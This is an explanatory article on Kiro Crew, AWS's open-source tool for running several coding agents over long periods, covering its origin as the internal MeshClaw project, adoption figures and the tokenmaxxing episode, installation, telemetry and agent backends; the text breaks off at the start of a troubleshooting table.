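# Kiro Crew, Amazon's open-source tool for running several coding agents

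## What Kiro Crew is and what was released

Kiro Crew is a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, that runs several AI coding agents at a time, for hours or days, on a computer the user controls. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it finishes a task. On 4 August 2026 AWS published Kiro Crew's source code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, under the Apache License 2.0. The licence allows anyone to run, read and change the program and share the changed version, including commercially, without paying AWS. The main condition is that they keep the copyright and licence notices. Before the release, Kiro Crew was an internal Amazon tool named MeshClaw.

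Kiro Crew's open-source licence covers its own code but not the coding agent it originally relied on. Darko Mesaros, a developer advocate at AWS, described Kiro Crew as "an application layer" over coding agents, in a statement quoted in Open Source For You's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew For Autonomous AI Engineering Teams* (2026). The program contains no language model, and at launch it had no coding agent of its own. All its work went through Kiro CLI, the proprietary command-line coding agent in AWS's Kiro family of products. AWS promises "No proprietary black boxes" on the product page, Kiro's *Keep work moving*, which is true of Kiro Crew's code but not of Kiro CLI. By 25 September 2026, Kiro's feature list included a preview in which other agents can do the work, among them Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and goose, which is open source.

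Kiro Crew keeps conversations, memory and files on the user's disk, but the language model runs on remote servers, so any code or log text that an agent puts in a prompt leaves the machine. Kiro advertised this local storage in its notes for version 0.1.2, the first public release, along with "no server to rent, no account to create". Kiro Crew has no accounts of its own, but Kiro CLI requires a sign-in.

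AWS has also changed the program quickly. According to Kiro's release notes, version 0.13.0 renamed one of the main working modes, moved two settings pages and turned on usage metrics reporting by default, so instructions written in August may no longer match the interface.

### What a coding agent does in one turn

A language model takes in text and returns text, so the program around it has to open files for it. *Agent Loop*, a chapter of a tutorial on Kiro CLI, gives an example. A developer asks for all the TODOs in a project, which are notes programmers leave in code about unfinished work. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the program to do something, in this case to run a text search over the source folder. The program runs the search and sends back the output. The model then writes a summary, and the turn ends because it requests no further tool.

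Bigger jobs go round the same circuit many times. In its guide to the agent, dated 4 August 2026, Kiro sets out the stages:

1. The program gathers the prompt, the conversation so far and any standing instructions for the project, and sends them to the model.
2. The model returns text, tool calls or both.
3. The program compares each tool call with the user's permission rules. A rule that denies an action overrides one that asks the user first, and a rule that asks overrides one that allows.
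4. The tool runs. It may edit a file, run a command or search the web.
5. The output joins the conversation, and the whole lot goes back to the model.

The last step makes long work awkward. A model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of one, and can take in only so many at once. Every file the agent opens and every test log it reads adds tokens to the conversation. As the conversation nears the limit, Kiro's agent replaces the older part with a summary so the work can continue, but the summary may leave out an important detail. Model use is also measured in tokens, so continuing a long conversation uses more tokens than continuing a short one.

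### Why the work stops when the chat closes

A session is one conversation with an agent, and its context is the prompts, replies and tool results that the model receives only in that conversation. "Most agent sessions end when the chat closes", Kiro wrote in the project's README, the introductory file in its repository. This happens because a coding agent in an editor or a terminal runs its loop as a process on the developer's machine, and closing the window normally ends that process. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the conversation can't continue unless a program reassembles it and sends it again.

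Leaving the window open is of limited help, because an agent that has finished its turn does nothing until somebody types again. A new session starts without the context of the previous one. When Kiro introduced an earlier autonomous agent, it complained that existing agents keep nothing once a session closes. It said this was worst in work across several repositories, where the developer has to set up the context for each one.

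Kiro Crew uses a long-running background process, the Gateway, to manage sessions, memory and schedules, so the agents keep working after a developer closes the browser tab. If the Gateway restarts, the saved sessions and the progress of long tasks are still on disk. But the Gateway runs on a particular computer, and the work stops if that computer is switched off. According to Kiro's *Cron & scheduling*, updated on 11 November 2026, a scheduled job is missed if the Gateway is down when the job is due.

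Running several sessions at once is practical because they can run unwatched and report when they finish or get stuck. A session can also start subagents, which are short-lived agents that each do one piece of the work and report back. Subagents speed up the work, and each agent's context holds only its own piece, so heavy log output from one service doesn't crowd out the evidence from another.

The main agent in a single Kiro command-line session could already start up to four subagents at once, according to *Subagents*, a page of the Kiro CLI documentation. Kiro Crew adds the ability to start and continue work when nobody is in the chat.

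### One incident, with a single agent and with Kiro Crew

InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* attributes the launch announcement on Kiro's site to Amazon engineers Bolin Chen, Zejiang Guo and Zezhen Xu. They argue that developers end up as "the integration layer between your own tools". Their examples include a sudden latency spike (a service that has become slow to respond) and an incident spread over several repositories. A repository is a project folder whose history of changes is recorded by the program git. The two problems could occur together if a slow request passed through three services, each with its own repository.

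With a single agent, the developer opens the first repository, describes the symptom, tells the agent which measurements and logs to check, and reads what it finds. If the cause isn't there, the developer opens the second repository and explains everything again, pasting in what the first search found. The developer also has to remember that something similar happened in the spring, and what the logs showed that time.

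The agent then makes the fix on a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main version of the code alone. The agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch that lets colleagues and automated tests check the changes first. The developer keeps checking whether the tests have passed, confirms that the service has sped up, and writes up the incident for whoever reported it.

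With Kiro Crew, the developer describes the symptom once. The agent can start a subagent for each repository, then combine their findings in the same conversation. According to Kiro's subagent documentation of 30 September 2026, each subagent starts with the user's stored preferences, lessons and project context but cannot see the current conversation, so the agent has to pass on whatever it and the developer have already worked out. If an earlier session left a record of the spring incident, the agent can use that too. Later, a heartbeat, which is a recurring check that reports only when something has changed, can monitor the pull request, and the agent can write the account and send it to the colleague.

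The software mostly takes over repeating background information, passing findings from one place to the next and checking whether the tests have finished. The developer still has to judge whether the proposed cause is the real one, approve any risky command and decide whether to merge the fix.

The announcement mentions the multi-repository incident only in passing, with no timings and no record of an actual investigation. The Stack's *Amazon open sources its enterprise safe OpenClaw-alike* reported that AWS chief executive Matt Garman named such incidents among the jobs for which Amazon staff had used the tool. That is reasonable evidence that people tried it, but it doesn't show how often the agents found the right cause.

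Two open protocols carry the traffic in this example, and their names are easy to confuse:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an agent to outside tools and data. An agent can use it to query a monitoring service or an issue tracker.
- The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) is a standard for connecting an agent to the program in which the user works. Kiro Crew sends its prompts over ACP and receives the model's text, tool calls and requests for approval as they occur.

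Because ACP is not specific to Kiro, code editors such as Zed can use Kiro's agent in the same way.

### Five ways of handing over work

Most requests still start in chat, and a fix to one file gains little from the features above. Kiro Crew has five ways to handle work that runs longer or has to start by itself. The example requests in the table follow Kiro's *Quick start* and the other launch and scheduling documentation.

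| Way of handing over | What starts the work | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long task | The user submits a spec | A project with a defined end, done in tested steps | Carry out a migration plan |
| Subagents | An agent, during a session | Independent pieces of work at the same time | Research three options and recommend one |
| Schedule | The clock | Work that recurs at set times | Summarise open work every weekday at nine |
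| Heartbeat | A repeated check | News of a change, and silence otherwise | Report when comments arrive on a pull request |
| Webhook | A message from another system | A response to an outside event | Investigate when an automated build fails |

A spec is a written description of a task with its goal, requirements and acceptance criteria. In the sample spec in Kiro's documentation of 25 September 2026, the goal is to rewrite a Node.js service in the Go language with the same behaviour. The spec requires every existing endpoint (an address at which other programs call the service) to keep working and the new version to handle the same load. The acceptance criteria include all the unit tests passing. Such criteria matter more here than in a chat because nobody may be present to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

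Kiro Crew's Task Runner, which splits a spec into steps and carries them out, normally edits files in a git worktree, a second working copy of the repository on its own branch. The developer can keep editing the original copy while the agent works in the other one for hours.

Schedules and heartbeats overlap, but a scheduled job normally delivers a result every time it runs, while a heartbeat reports only when something it monitors changes. A heartbeat therefore suits a deployment whose finish time is unknown. Webhooks were part of the first public release, but by 11 November 2026 Kiro's documentation listed them as a "Feature Preview" that users have to turn on.

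The routes also combine. A scheduled job can start a long task, and a step in a long task can call on subagents.

### Where it sits among the Kiro products

AWS's first Kiro product was a code editor, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered when it came out as a preview in July of that year. Several others have joined it, and they share one underlying agent:

- The Kiro editor is a desktop program in which the developer works on code alongside the agent and sees its proposed changes in place.
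- Kiro CLI offers the same agent in a terminal, and it can also run inside scripts with no one at the keyboard.
- Kiro Web runs the agent in a browser session on AWS's servers, where it works on a copy of the user's repositories and returns its changes as pull requests.
- Kiro Mobile starts and steers those cloud sessions from a phone.

*Kiro*, an entry by Pozo Ramos on the programming site Real Python, updated on 25 October 2026, describes Kiro Crew as an open-source personal agent that runs locally or on the user's own remote hardware. Kiro Crew sits on top of the command-line agent and reads the instructions, skills and custom agents the user has already set up for that agent.

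SiliconANGLE's launch-day article *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026) distinguishes Kiro Crew from Kiro's existing "autonomous mode" by scope. Autonomous mode handles individual tasks within one session, while Kiro Crew keeps working across sessions, retains memory between them, and runs scheduled jobs. This fairly describes how Kiro Crew differs from a single command-line session.

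It fits Kiro Web less well. Kiro's guide of 4 August already described browser sessions that keep running after the user closes the laptop, and automations that run on a schedule. By 21 October, Kiro's web documentation also described how a single session could coordinate changes across several repositories. A developer who only wants an agent to work overnight on code hosted at GitHub can therefore use Kiro Web without maintaining a machine. The case for Kiro Crew is stronger when the work has to happen on the user's own hardware, with the files and tools already there, or when the user wants to change how the program behaves.

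## How an internal Amazon project became public

Kiro Crew began as a side project by three Amazon engineers. According to InfoQ, Bolin Chen and Zezhen Xu are senior software engineers at Amazon, and Zejiang Guo is a principal engineer at AWS. In their launch announcement for Kiro, they write that they wanted to give agents several tasks at once, walk away and come back to "something worth reviewing". Amazon's staff had no simple tool for this, so the three engineers built one, named it MeshClaw and used it themselves first.

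### OpenClaw as the model

MeshClaw was modeled on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer. OpenClaw became "a viral sensation in February" 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, published on 12 May. The three engineers report "less than 6 months" of internal use before the launch on 4 August, so it began in early February at the earliest. MeshClaw therefore spread inside Amazon after OpenClaw took off, or at about the same time. The engineers say they drew inspiration from OpenClaw's "momentum" and from other tools whose agents learn from experience.

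In both programs, an agent runs on the user's own hardware, connects to everyday software and acts on the user's behalf. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that by May, MeshClaw could start code deployments, sort email and work with the chat program Slack. According to an internal memo quoted in the article, MeshClaw "dreams overnight to consolidate what it learned".

It is unclear what else MeshClaw took from OpenClaw. Chen, Guo and Xu mention no shared code, and they built MeshClaw on Kiro CLI, which was already their usual coding tool. The German technology site heise, in *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, called MeshClaw an OpenClaw "variant", which suggests a closer relationship than the engineers' account supports.

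### The security requirements

Chen, Guo and Xu write that they "needed something that met our security requirements for internal development work". They don't list those requirements or explain which of them OpenClaw failed to meet. The best available guide is the set of protections they built into the public version:

- An operating-system sandbox keeps the agent's processes away from chosen files.
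- Deny rules block certain commands by default, and further checks look for suspicious patterns and invalid input.
- Blocks on sensitive file paths keep the agent away from stored passwords and keys, and a filter removes credentials from its output.
- A signed audit log records every action.

Judging by this list, Amazon probably wanted to keep credentials away from agents, stop dangerous commands and be able to check afterwards what the agents had done. Those would be reasonable demands for a tool that could start a deployment with an engineer's own access.

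Several employees told the Financial Times in May that they worried a tool with permission to act for its user might make mistakes or do things nobody intended. One said, "The default security posture terrifies me." The launch announcement describes Kiro Crew as "built to be safe from the first commit". AWS may have tightened the default settings between May and August, but its claim covers the project's whole history, so the employee's remark counts against it.

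### 39,000 users in under six months

Other employees started using MeshClaw and adding to it. According to the three engineers, people who found a gap in their own workflow built what was missing and left it in the tool for everyone else. Much of this work, such as small fixes for unusual cases, would otherwise have stayed in a backlog. AWS gave four figures for the growth that followed, including the number of commits, which are sets of changes saved in git.

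| AWS's figure | What it works out to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 39,000 users in under six months | At least 1,500 new users a week on average | How often people used it, and how many stopped |
| Nearly 500 contributors | About 1.3% of users | How many contributed more than once |
| 597 updates | About 23 a week | What AWS counts as an update |
| 143 commits a week on average | Some 3,700 commits, if the pace held for 26 weeks | The size and quality of the changes |

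On these numbers the average contributor made seven or eight commits, though a small group probably made most of them. The Financial Times, citing internal documents, reported in May that "more than three dozen" employees had worked on the tool. The count twelve weeks later was more than ten times as high. Rather than growth in the number of contributors, the more likely reason is that the May figure described a core team, while the later one included anyone who had ever supplied a change.

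The public repository showed 1,794 commits on 9 August, five days after the release, less than half of the estimated 3,700. AWS may have left out some of the internal history, or the average of 143 commits a week may cover a shorter period. At that rate, 1,794 commits would take about twelve and a half weeks.

AWS counted 39,000 "builders", an Amazon term for staff who make things, though InfoQ called them developers. The launch announcement describes a community "across many roles, not just engineers", so the figure can't be used to work out what share of Amazon's developers took up the tool.

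AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that more than 39,000 builders "had used" the tool, according to The Stack. That total would include people who tried MeshClaw once in March as well as people who ran it every day. The closest measure of regular use is Amazon's statement to the Financial Times that the tool enabled "thousands of Amazonians to automate repetitive tasks each day". Taken literally, that means thousands of daily users in May. Amazon gave no exact number, and the 39,000 total dates from almost three months later, so the two figures can't show what share of users were active.

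None of the four figures measures the quality of the work. An update may fix a fault that the previous one introduced. The project's contributors also all have coding agents, which make commits easy to produce, so a high commit count is weaker evidence of effort than it would have been a few years ago.

### Needless tasks and token counts

In its May report, the Financial Times also wrote that, according to some employees, colleagues were giving MeshClaw unnecessary work to raise their token counts. "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage," one said. The practice is called tokenmaxxing.

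Staff blamed pressure from the company, which had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and, earlier in 2026, had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. MeshClaw was well suited to raising a user's score because its agents could keep using tokens while the user did something else.

Amazon had told employees that it would not use the token statistics in performance evaluations. It had also stopped posting the statistics for whole teams, so that only the employees themselves and their managers could see them. A person familiar with the matter said Amazon discouraged managers from using token counts to judge performance. Several employees believed their managers were watching the numbers anyway. In the statement the newspaper printed, Amazon defended MeshClaw as an example of "empowering teams" to experiment with AI and did not mention needless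 tasks.

*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in Fortune, quotes an explanation from Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson: "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for." But he also thought that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. The difficulty is finding one that people can't satisfy with pointless activity. The article connects the episode with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

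Something similar happened at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token consumption. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million per worker. According to the Financial Times, Meta employees also ran up tokens to improve their standing, which suggests that the rankings caused this behavior more than anything specific to MeshClaw did.

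### Amazon removes the leaderboard

Amazon shut down its Kirorank leaderboard in May 2026. According to heise's summary of a later Financial Times report, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the leaderboard had started with "good intentions" but that employees had inflated their token use and cost the company money. Treadwell reportedly asked them to stop using AI for its own sake. Amazon told the newspaper that a group of employees had created the dashboard to draw attention to what AI could do, and that it was never an official or approved tool.

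404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* gives a different official reason. Amazon announced internally that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and wasted money, and some admitted to cheating. One cheated after managers said the employee wasn't using AI enough, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that the statistics didn't matter.

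Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that the scheme tracked the use of tools including Kiro and gave employees internal badges called PhoneTool awards. Even an unofficial ranking can affect behaviour if colleagues can see the badges.

Amazon continued to measure AI use but switched to a metric called "normalised deployments", which heise describes as a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. On 27 October it revised its guidelines for software engineers. The company's summary, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), puts the outcome of the work ahead of the choice of tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and distinguished engineer in Amazon's stores business, called token counts and lines of code "deeply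 flawed" measures of productivity.

Terkowitz nonetheless kept the adoption metrics, saying they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Under Terkowitz's rules, managers should find out why the lightest AI users on their teams use it so little, and check whether the heaviest users' output is rising to match their use. An engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should write down why and tell a manager, which Terkowitz called "a finding, not a failing". These rules should reduce the benefit of running an agent on a pointless task, though an employee may still prefer not to be the lightest user on the team.

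### What this does to the adoption figure

The reporting is good evidence that some employees used extra tokens for show. The Financial Times relied on several employees, some of whom described what colleagues did, and 404 Media found people who admitted doing it. No one measured how common this was or what share of MeshClaw's activity it accounted for.

Padding also inflates token counts more than user counts. An employee who runs ten agents with no real work to do uses a great many tokens but is still one user. Padding raises the 39,000 figure only when somebody starts using MeshClaw for that purpose alone. If one user in ten had done so, about 35,000 would remain, which is still a lot of people for a side project. That share is hypothetical, and there is no evidence for any particular one.

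The 80% target may have done more to increase the number of users, because it gave developers a reason to open an AI tool each week, though not necessarily MeshClaw. Muhammad Ishaq, chief technology officer at the software company Nextbridge, praised the adoption as growth "without a mandate" in a comment quoted by InfoQ. Amazon may not have ordered staff to use MeshClaw, but it did set a target for using AI. Three people familiar with the matter also told the Financial Times that Amazon had begun deploying the tool widely in the weeks before the May report, so the company helped MeshClaw spread while staff were under pressure to use AI.

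The 39,000 figure is believable as a count of people who tried the tool, but it's poor evidence that they found it useful. The nearly 500 people who contributed changes are better evidence, because there are easier ways to raise a token count than writing a feature for MeshClaw.

### Who runs the public project

The three engineers write that AWS opened the code because users' small additions had made MeshClaw what it was, and AWS wanted outsiders to contribute in the same way. They also write that people should be able to read and change a program that has access to their code.

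A steering committee of maintainers, the people responsible for the code, runs the project. A public file in the repository, MAINTAINERS.md, lists their names. Kiro calls the arrangement "deliberately minimal". Anyone who wants to change the program or its rules files a proposal as a pull request. Other developers debate it in the repository, and the decision is recorded there.

Anyone can propose changes to Kiro Crew and argue for them in public, but for now Amazon's employees have the final say. The project started with maintainers from Kiro and AWS only. The Kiro team said that the group "can grow to include maintainers from outside our teams" as trusted contributors emerge, but gave no date or criteria. A developer who disagrees with a decision can copy the code and continue separately, as the Apache licence allows, but then has to maintain that copy.

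AWS, which sells its own coding agent, also promised to accept integrations with rival coding tools and model providers. It said a contribution that helps developers belongs in the project "whether or not it maps to Kiro's own product strategy". Support for other agents is in preview, an early sign that AWS intends to keep that promise.

Changes reach users in stages. According to Kiro's README in early August, the project builds an untested Nightly version every day from the latest code. Release candidates go to Insider users, who get features days or weeks early but encounter more bugs. An Insider build becomes the Stable version once it has proved reliable for long enough, with no fixed timetable. The project considers running an early version and reporting faults "a real contribution", so people can help without writing code.

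Developers can also build Apps, which add a custom screen to Kiro Crew and the agents and schedules that support it. One App available at launch lets users manage feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, through the LaunchDarkly service. Companies can use Apps to connect their own products to Kiro Crew without changing the core program.

### Since August

Kiro Crew's first public version was 0.1.2. Version 0.14.0 followed four months later, around the time of re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, in early December. If AWS skipped no numbers, it released thirteen minor versions in that time, or one every nine or ten days. The main addition in 0.14.0 was a way for an organisation to share one installation, which いわさ (2026) tried out in *Kiro Crew をチームで共有して利用できる「Shared Kiro Crew」を使ってみた* on the Japanese engineering site DevelopersIO.

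An undated demonstration on Kiro's product page shows an agent monitoring the project's GitHub backlog, which has 1,468 open issues, 316 of them opened in the previous seven days. Issues include feature requests as well as bug reports, so a long list partly reflects interest in the program. The Kiro team promised at launch that its engineers would respond to every issue and pull request. At the rate in the demonstration, that would mean about 45 new issues a day.

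In September, Kiro Crew still had to attract outside developers. A job advertisement for an open-source community manager, reposted on AbilityLinks, describes an "engaged developer base" but adds, "What's missing is someone to translate that internal energy into external growth". The successful candidate would have to reach developers who had never heard of the project. The same advertisement says that "hundreds of engineers" adopted the tool inside Amazon, while the launch announcement gives a figure of 39,000 builders. The smaller number may refer to the people who reported bugs and contributed code, since it is closer to AWS's count of contributors.

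AWS can track use outside the company through an anonymous message that, according to Kiro's README, each installed copy sends the maintainers once a day by default. The message contains a random identifier, the versions of Kiro Crew and Python, the installation method and whether this is the first run. Users can turn the messages off, and one person may have several copies, so the total won't match the number of people. The messages do give AWS a daily count of active copies, which would be a better measure of regular use than the number of people who have ever tried the program.

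## Installing it and choosing where it runs

A working installation needs the Gateway, the background process that manages sessions, and a coding agent for it to control, both on the same computer. The user can be somewhere else, because the Gateway accepts messages from a desktop app, a web dashboard, a terminal and several chat services. The choice of computer therefore determines when the agents can work and which files they can reach.

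### The path of one message

Suppose a developer on a train sends a Slack message asking why last night's build failed. The message goes through these steps, according to the README that Kiro published in early August:

1. Slack delivers the message over a connection that the Gateway opened. Because the connection starts from the Gateway's side, the developer doesn't have to expose the machine to incoming traffic.
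2. The Gateway finds the session that belongs to that Slack thread, or starts a new one. It adds relevant memories and skills to the message and applies the user's security policy.
3. The session sends the resulting prompt over ACP to the agent backend, the coding agent that does the work.
4. The backend streams its progress back. If a tool call needs approval, the Gateway asks the developer in Slack and waits for an answer.
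5. The Gateway posts the final reply in the thread and saves the state of the conversation. The developer can open the same session in the dashboard later.

According to Kiro's *Troubleshooting* guide of 28 October 2026, the Gateway also ignores Slack messages from anyone but the owner by default, and the sender gets no error. A colleague who tries the bot may therefore think it is broken.

### Why a session need not be its own process

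Kiro Crew can start a separate agent process (a running program with its own area of memory) for each session, or run several sessions through one shared process that tracks which messages belong to which conversation. In both cases the model receives only the context of the session it is working on, so Kiro describes a session as a "logical isolation boundary".

Sharing a process probably saves memory and start-up time. The Gateway can also start a few sessions in advance. Kiro estimated in October that the first message in a new tab otherwise takes an extra three to five seconds.

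Separate sessions are only partly isolated from each other. A crash in a shared process can interrupt every session that uses it, though Kiro Crew recreates a session and retries after a crash. Two sessions in the same project folder work on the same files and can overwrite each other's edits. Kiro's *Configuration* reference of 20 October lists a setting, on by default, that lets eligible agents read, message and stop other sessions. Separate sessions keep conversations from getting mixed up, but they don't reliably keep a secret in one conversation from an agent in another.

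### Four ways to install it

At launch, Kiro's *Installation* guide offered four routes, and all four were still there in October:

- The desktop app suits someone trying the tool on their own computer. It starts a Gateway if none is running, guides the user through sign-in and updates itself.
- The one-line install is a terminal command that downloads a ready-made package. It suits people who prefer a browser and a terminal, and Linux machines too old for the desktop app.
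- The Docker image is a packaged copy that runs in a container, which is a partly isolated environment with its own files. Kiro recommends it for a server that stays on.
- A source build compiles the program from the public code. It makes sense for people who want to change Kiro Crew.

Before installing the package, the one-line installer compares its SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the published hash. This catches a damaged or altered package, but the user still has to trust the installation script.

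With the desktop app, the user opens the program and signs in. The one-line route takes more steps:

1. Run the install command.
2. Run `kirocrew setup`, which asks where to keep data and which agent and credentials to use.
3. Run `kirocrew doctor`, which checks the agent, its sign-in, the configuration and any connected tools. On a new machine it may report that nobody has signed in yet.
4. Run `kirocrew gateway` to start the Gateway, then open the dashboard in a browser at port 5476 on the same machine.
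5. Sign in to Kiro by following the instructions in the dashboard, which provide a short code to confirm in the browser.

A source build needs the same steps after compiling. Docker users run one command inside the container to sign in and another to create a login link for the dashboard. The link expires within minutes, so Kiro's *Running 24/7* guide (4 August) advises opening it immediately. The container also prints a link when it starts, but that one has usually expired by the time anyone reads the log.

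At launch, building from source required Python 3.10 and version 18 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript. Within weeks, the minimum versions had risen to Python 3.12 and Node.js 22, according to the 20 October revision of Kiro's *Installation* guide. The desktop app and the Docker image don't require users to have Node.js, and the one-line installer supplies a suitable Python by default.

In August, Windows users had to install Kiro Crew from source, and it would not run agents until they accepted that no operating-system sandbox was available. By October, it had a signed Windows installer with automatic updates. On Linux, the desktop app requires version 2.34 or later of the system library glibc, which excludes Ubuntu 20.04, Debian 11 and Amazon Linux 2. Users of those systems can use the one-line install instead.

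### Picking a release channel

Stable is the default channel and the sensible choice for real work. Users who want features early and can tolerate more bugs can switch to Insider. Desktop app users switch in the settings, those who used the one-line install rerun the installer with a different channel name, and Docker users download a different image.

The desktop version of Nightly, the untested daily build, installs as a separate app beside the regular one, but both apps use the same data folder by default, as Kiro warns in the README. A bug in Nightly could damage the memory and sessions that the stable version relies on. Setting the variable `KIROCREW_HOME` to a different folder avoids this.

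According to Releasebot's *Kiro Release Notes* (2026), Kiro added an edition for organisations, Kiro Crew LTS, on 10 November 2026, with its own update channel. Users must sign in through Kiro CLI with an organisation account before opening it. Kiro's *Changelog* warns that they may otherwise see a Gateway error, because this edition has no sign-in window.

The updater for source installations waits for active chats, scheduled runs and long tasks to finish before it installs an update. A Docker container never updates itself, so the user downloads a newer image and recreates the container, and the saved data carries over. Anyone who needs consistent behaviour can pin the installation to an exact version.

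### Laptop, container or server

| | Laptop | Container on the laptop | Remote Linux server |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the laptop sleeps | Agents and schedules stop | Agents and schedules stop | Work continues |
| Who can reach the dashboard | Someone using the laptop | Someone using the laptop, with Kiro's suggested settings | Someone with a login token and a secure connection to the server |
| Where history stays | The laptop's disk | A Docker storage volume on the laptop | The server's disk |
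| Where the agents' copy of the code stays | The laptop's disk | Inside the container, or in a laptop folder the user shares with it | The server's disk |

A laptop is the easiest place to start because the repositories, tools and credentials are already there. Running `kirocrew service install` registers the Gateway as a system service, so it restarts after a crash and starts when the computer boots. The service can't stop a laptop from going to sleep, so an overnight task needs a machine that stays on.

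A container doesn't solve the sleep problem either, but it normally lets the agents see only the files inside it and the folders the user has shared. Kiro's example command shares no project folder, so the user has to share one or copy the repository into the container.

A remote server suits work that must continue overnight. According to Kiro, the server needs at least about 10 GB of memory, and 16 GB is comfortable, because connected tools use a lot when they start. Two processor cores are enough for one user. The server also needs its own copies of the repositories and any credentials the agents use, so those credentials are stored on a machine that is always online.

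The dashboard on the server accepts connections only from the server itself. To use it from a laptop, the developer opens an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes the server's port 5476 appear as a port on the laptop. This is much safer than opening the port to the internet, since anyone who got into the dashboard could give instructions to an agent with access to the developer's code.

Kiro describes reaching the dashboard from a phone through a tunnelling service such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which gives the dashboard a public address. Users still need a login token, which in August lasted one hour by default and could last up to 20 hours. Kiro recommends a tunnelling service that adds its own login check. Someone who only wants to send requests and approve actions can use Slack or Telegram and keep the dashboard private. Version 0.3.0 added the option to publish the dashboard on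 a private network run through Tailscale, according to Kiro's *Crew Mode, a Built-in Agent Browser, and Wider Platform Support*.

A developer can start on a laptop and move to a server later. The repository contains a script that copies memory, settings, skills and schedules, and can preview the transfer. Anyone copying the files by hand also needs the database's write-ahead log, a separate file that holds the most recent changes. Without it, the server may start with an old copy of the memory.

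### What still leaves the machine

Model requests are the largest flow of data, and they can contain screenshots as well as code and command output. Even if Kiro Crew is hosted in Germany, for example, the model may process the code elsewhere. Kiro said in its November notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, then in preview for organisations, runs only in the United States. The company keeps all traffic to that model for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and AWS staff may review requests that automated checks have flagged.

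Kiro Crew also sends a daily signal that AWS uses to count active copies. As of August, the signal included a random identifier so that AWS wouldn't count a copy twice in one day. AWS used the Kiro Crew and Python versions in the signal to see which releases people still used and when it could raise the minimum Python version. The signal also included the installation method and a first-run marker, which showed how people installed the program and which copies were new.

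Kiro cut the signal from nine fields to five, removing the operating system, processor type, release channel and governance status because the combination could make a copy easier to single out. The signal contains no prompts, code, file names or usernames, and Kiro says it has set the receiving servers not to log IP addresses. Installing or updating an App from the official catalogue sends a separate anonymous receipt.

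Users can turn off both the signal and the receipts under Settings → Privacy or with `kirocrew telemetry disable`. The command `kirocrew telemetry status` prints what the program would send. Kiro Crew also leaves the signal off in automated build systems and in copies with a non-standard data folder.

Version 0.13.0, available by the end of November, began collecting a broader set of product metrics by default. Kiro says that an earlier opt-out still applies and that setting `telemetry.enabled` to false prevents the collection. In October, that setting was off by default and controlled performance measurements that stayed on the machine. Kiro Crew applies the current default to any setting missing from the user's configuration file, so people who had never changed this one probably began sending these metrics when they upgraded. They may want to check the Privacy page even if they were happy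 with the daily signal.

Connected services receive data too. Replies in Slack pass through Slack's servers, and outside tools receive the queries that agents send them. But searching stored memories by meaning happens locally, using a model of about 610 MB that the Gateway downloads first.

### From Kiro CLI to other agent backends

At launch, Kiro Crew worked only with Kiro CLI, AWS's proprietary agent. A developer who forked the project would still have had to use Kiro CLI or write support for another agent.

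AWS reduced this dependence in several steps. According to Kiro's *Changelog*, version 0.5.0 switched from relying on Kiro CLI's internal file layout to using its published interface. That should make Kiro Crew less likely to break when AWS reorganises Kiro CLI. In September, Kiro listed a preview of other backends that offered a choice of seven, including OpenCode and Pi.

Kiro calls a backend a "harness". Earlier in 2026, AWS had three harnesses for its own products: one in TypeScript for the editor, one in Rust for the command line and one in Python for the web version. They stored sessions differently and used incompatible permission rules, so AWS had to build each new feature three times. Kiro has since described a single replacement that runs as a separate process next to the code.

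Kiro Agent, the replacement for Kiro CLI, became the default backend in version 0.11.0 for anyone who hadn't already chosen one. The desktop app, which used to include Kiro CLI, now comes with Kiro Agent instead. Most new users therefore don't need Kiro CLI, but they still need an AWS agent and a Kiro sign-in.

The practical differences between the backends are as follows:

- Kiro Agent needs no separate installation in the desktop app. Its sessions can answer when an MCP server asks for more information, and a change to the MCP settings takes effect in an open chat. Before this, Kiro notes, such a change reset every chat.
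- Kiro CLI remains available, and Kiro Crew keeps it for users who had selected it. Since 0.11.0, desktop users have had to install it themselves.
- Claude Code and Codex let developers keep an agent they already know. They normally need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, so model use goes on a different bill. In 0.13.0, a main chat can give work to a second chat that runs on one of them, but this is a preview that users have to turn on.
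- OpenCode, Pi and goose offer a way to avoid AWS's agent altogether. With goose, both the agent and Kiro Crew are open source, although the language model usually still runs on another company's servers.
- DeepSeek Harness had its own entry in the October configuration reference. Its settings can refer to keys in Kiro Crew's encrypted store, so the user doesn't have to write them in the configuration file.

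The default backend is the easiest to get running on a first installation, since AWS tests the desktop app with it. The other companies' agents better suit someone who already pays for one or objects to a proprietary agent. It's worth trying any backend on a short task before leaving it to run overnight.

### When the installation doesn't work

`kirocrew doctor` checks most of the parts at once, so it is the first thing to run. The common faults and fixes below come from Kiro's October troubleshooting guide.

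| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
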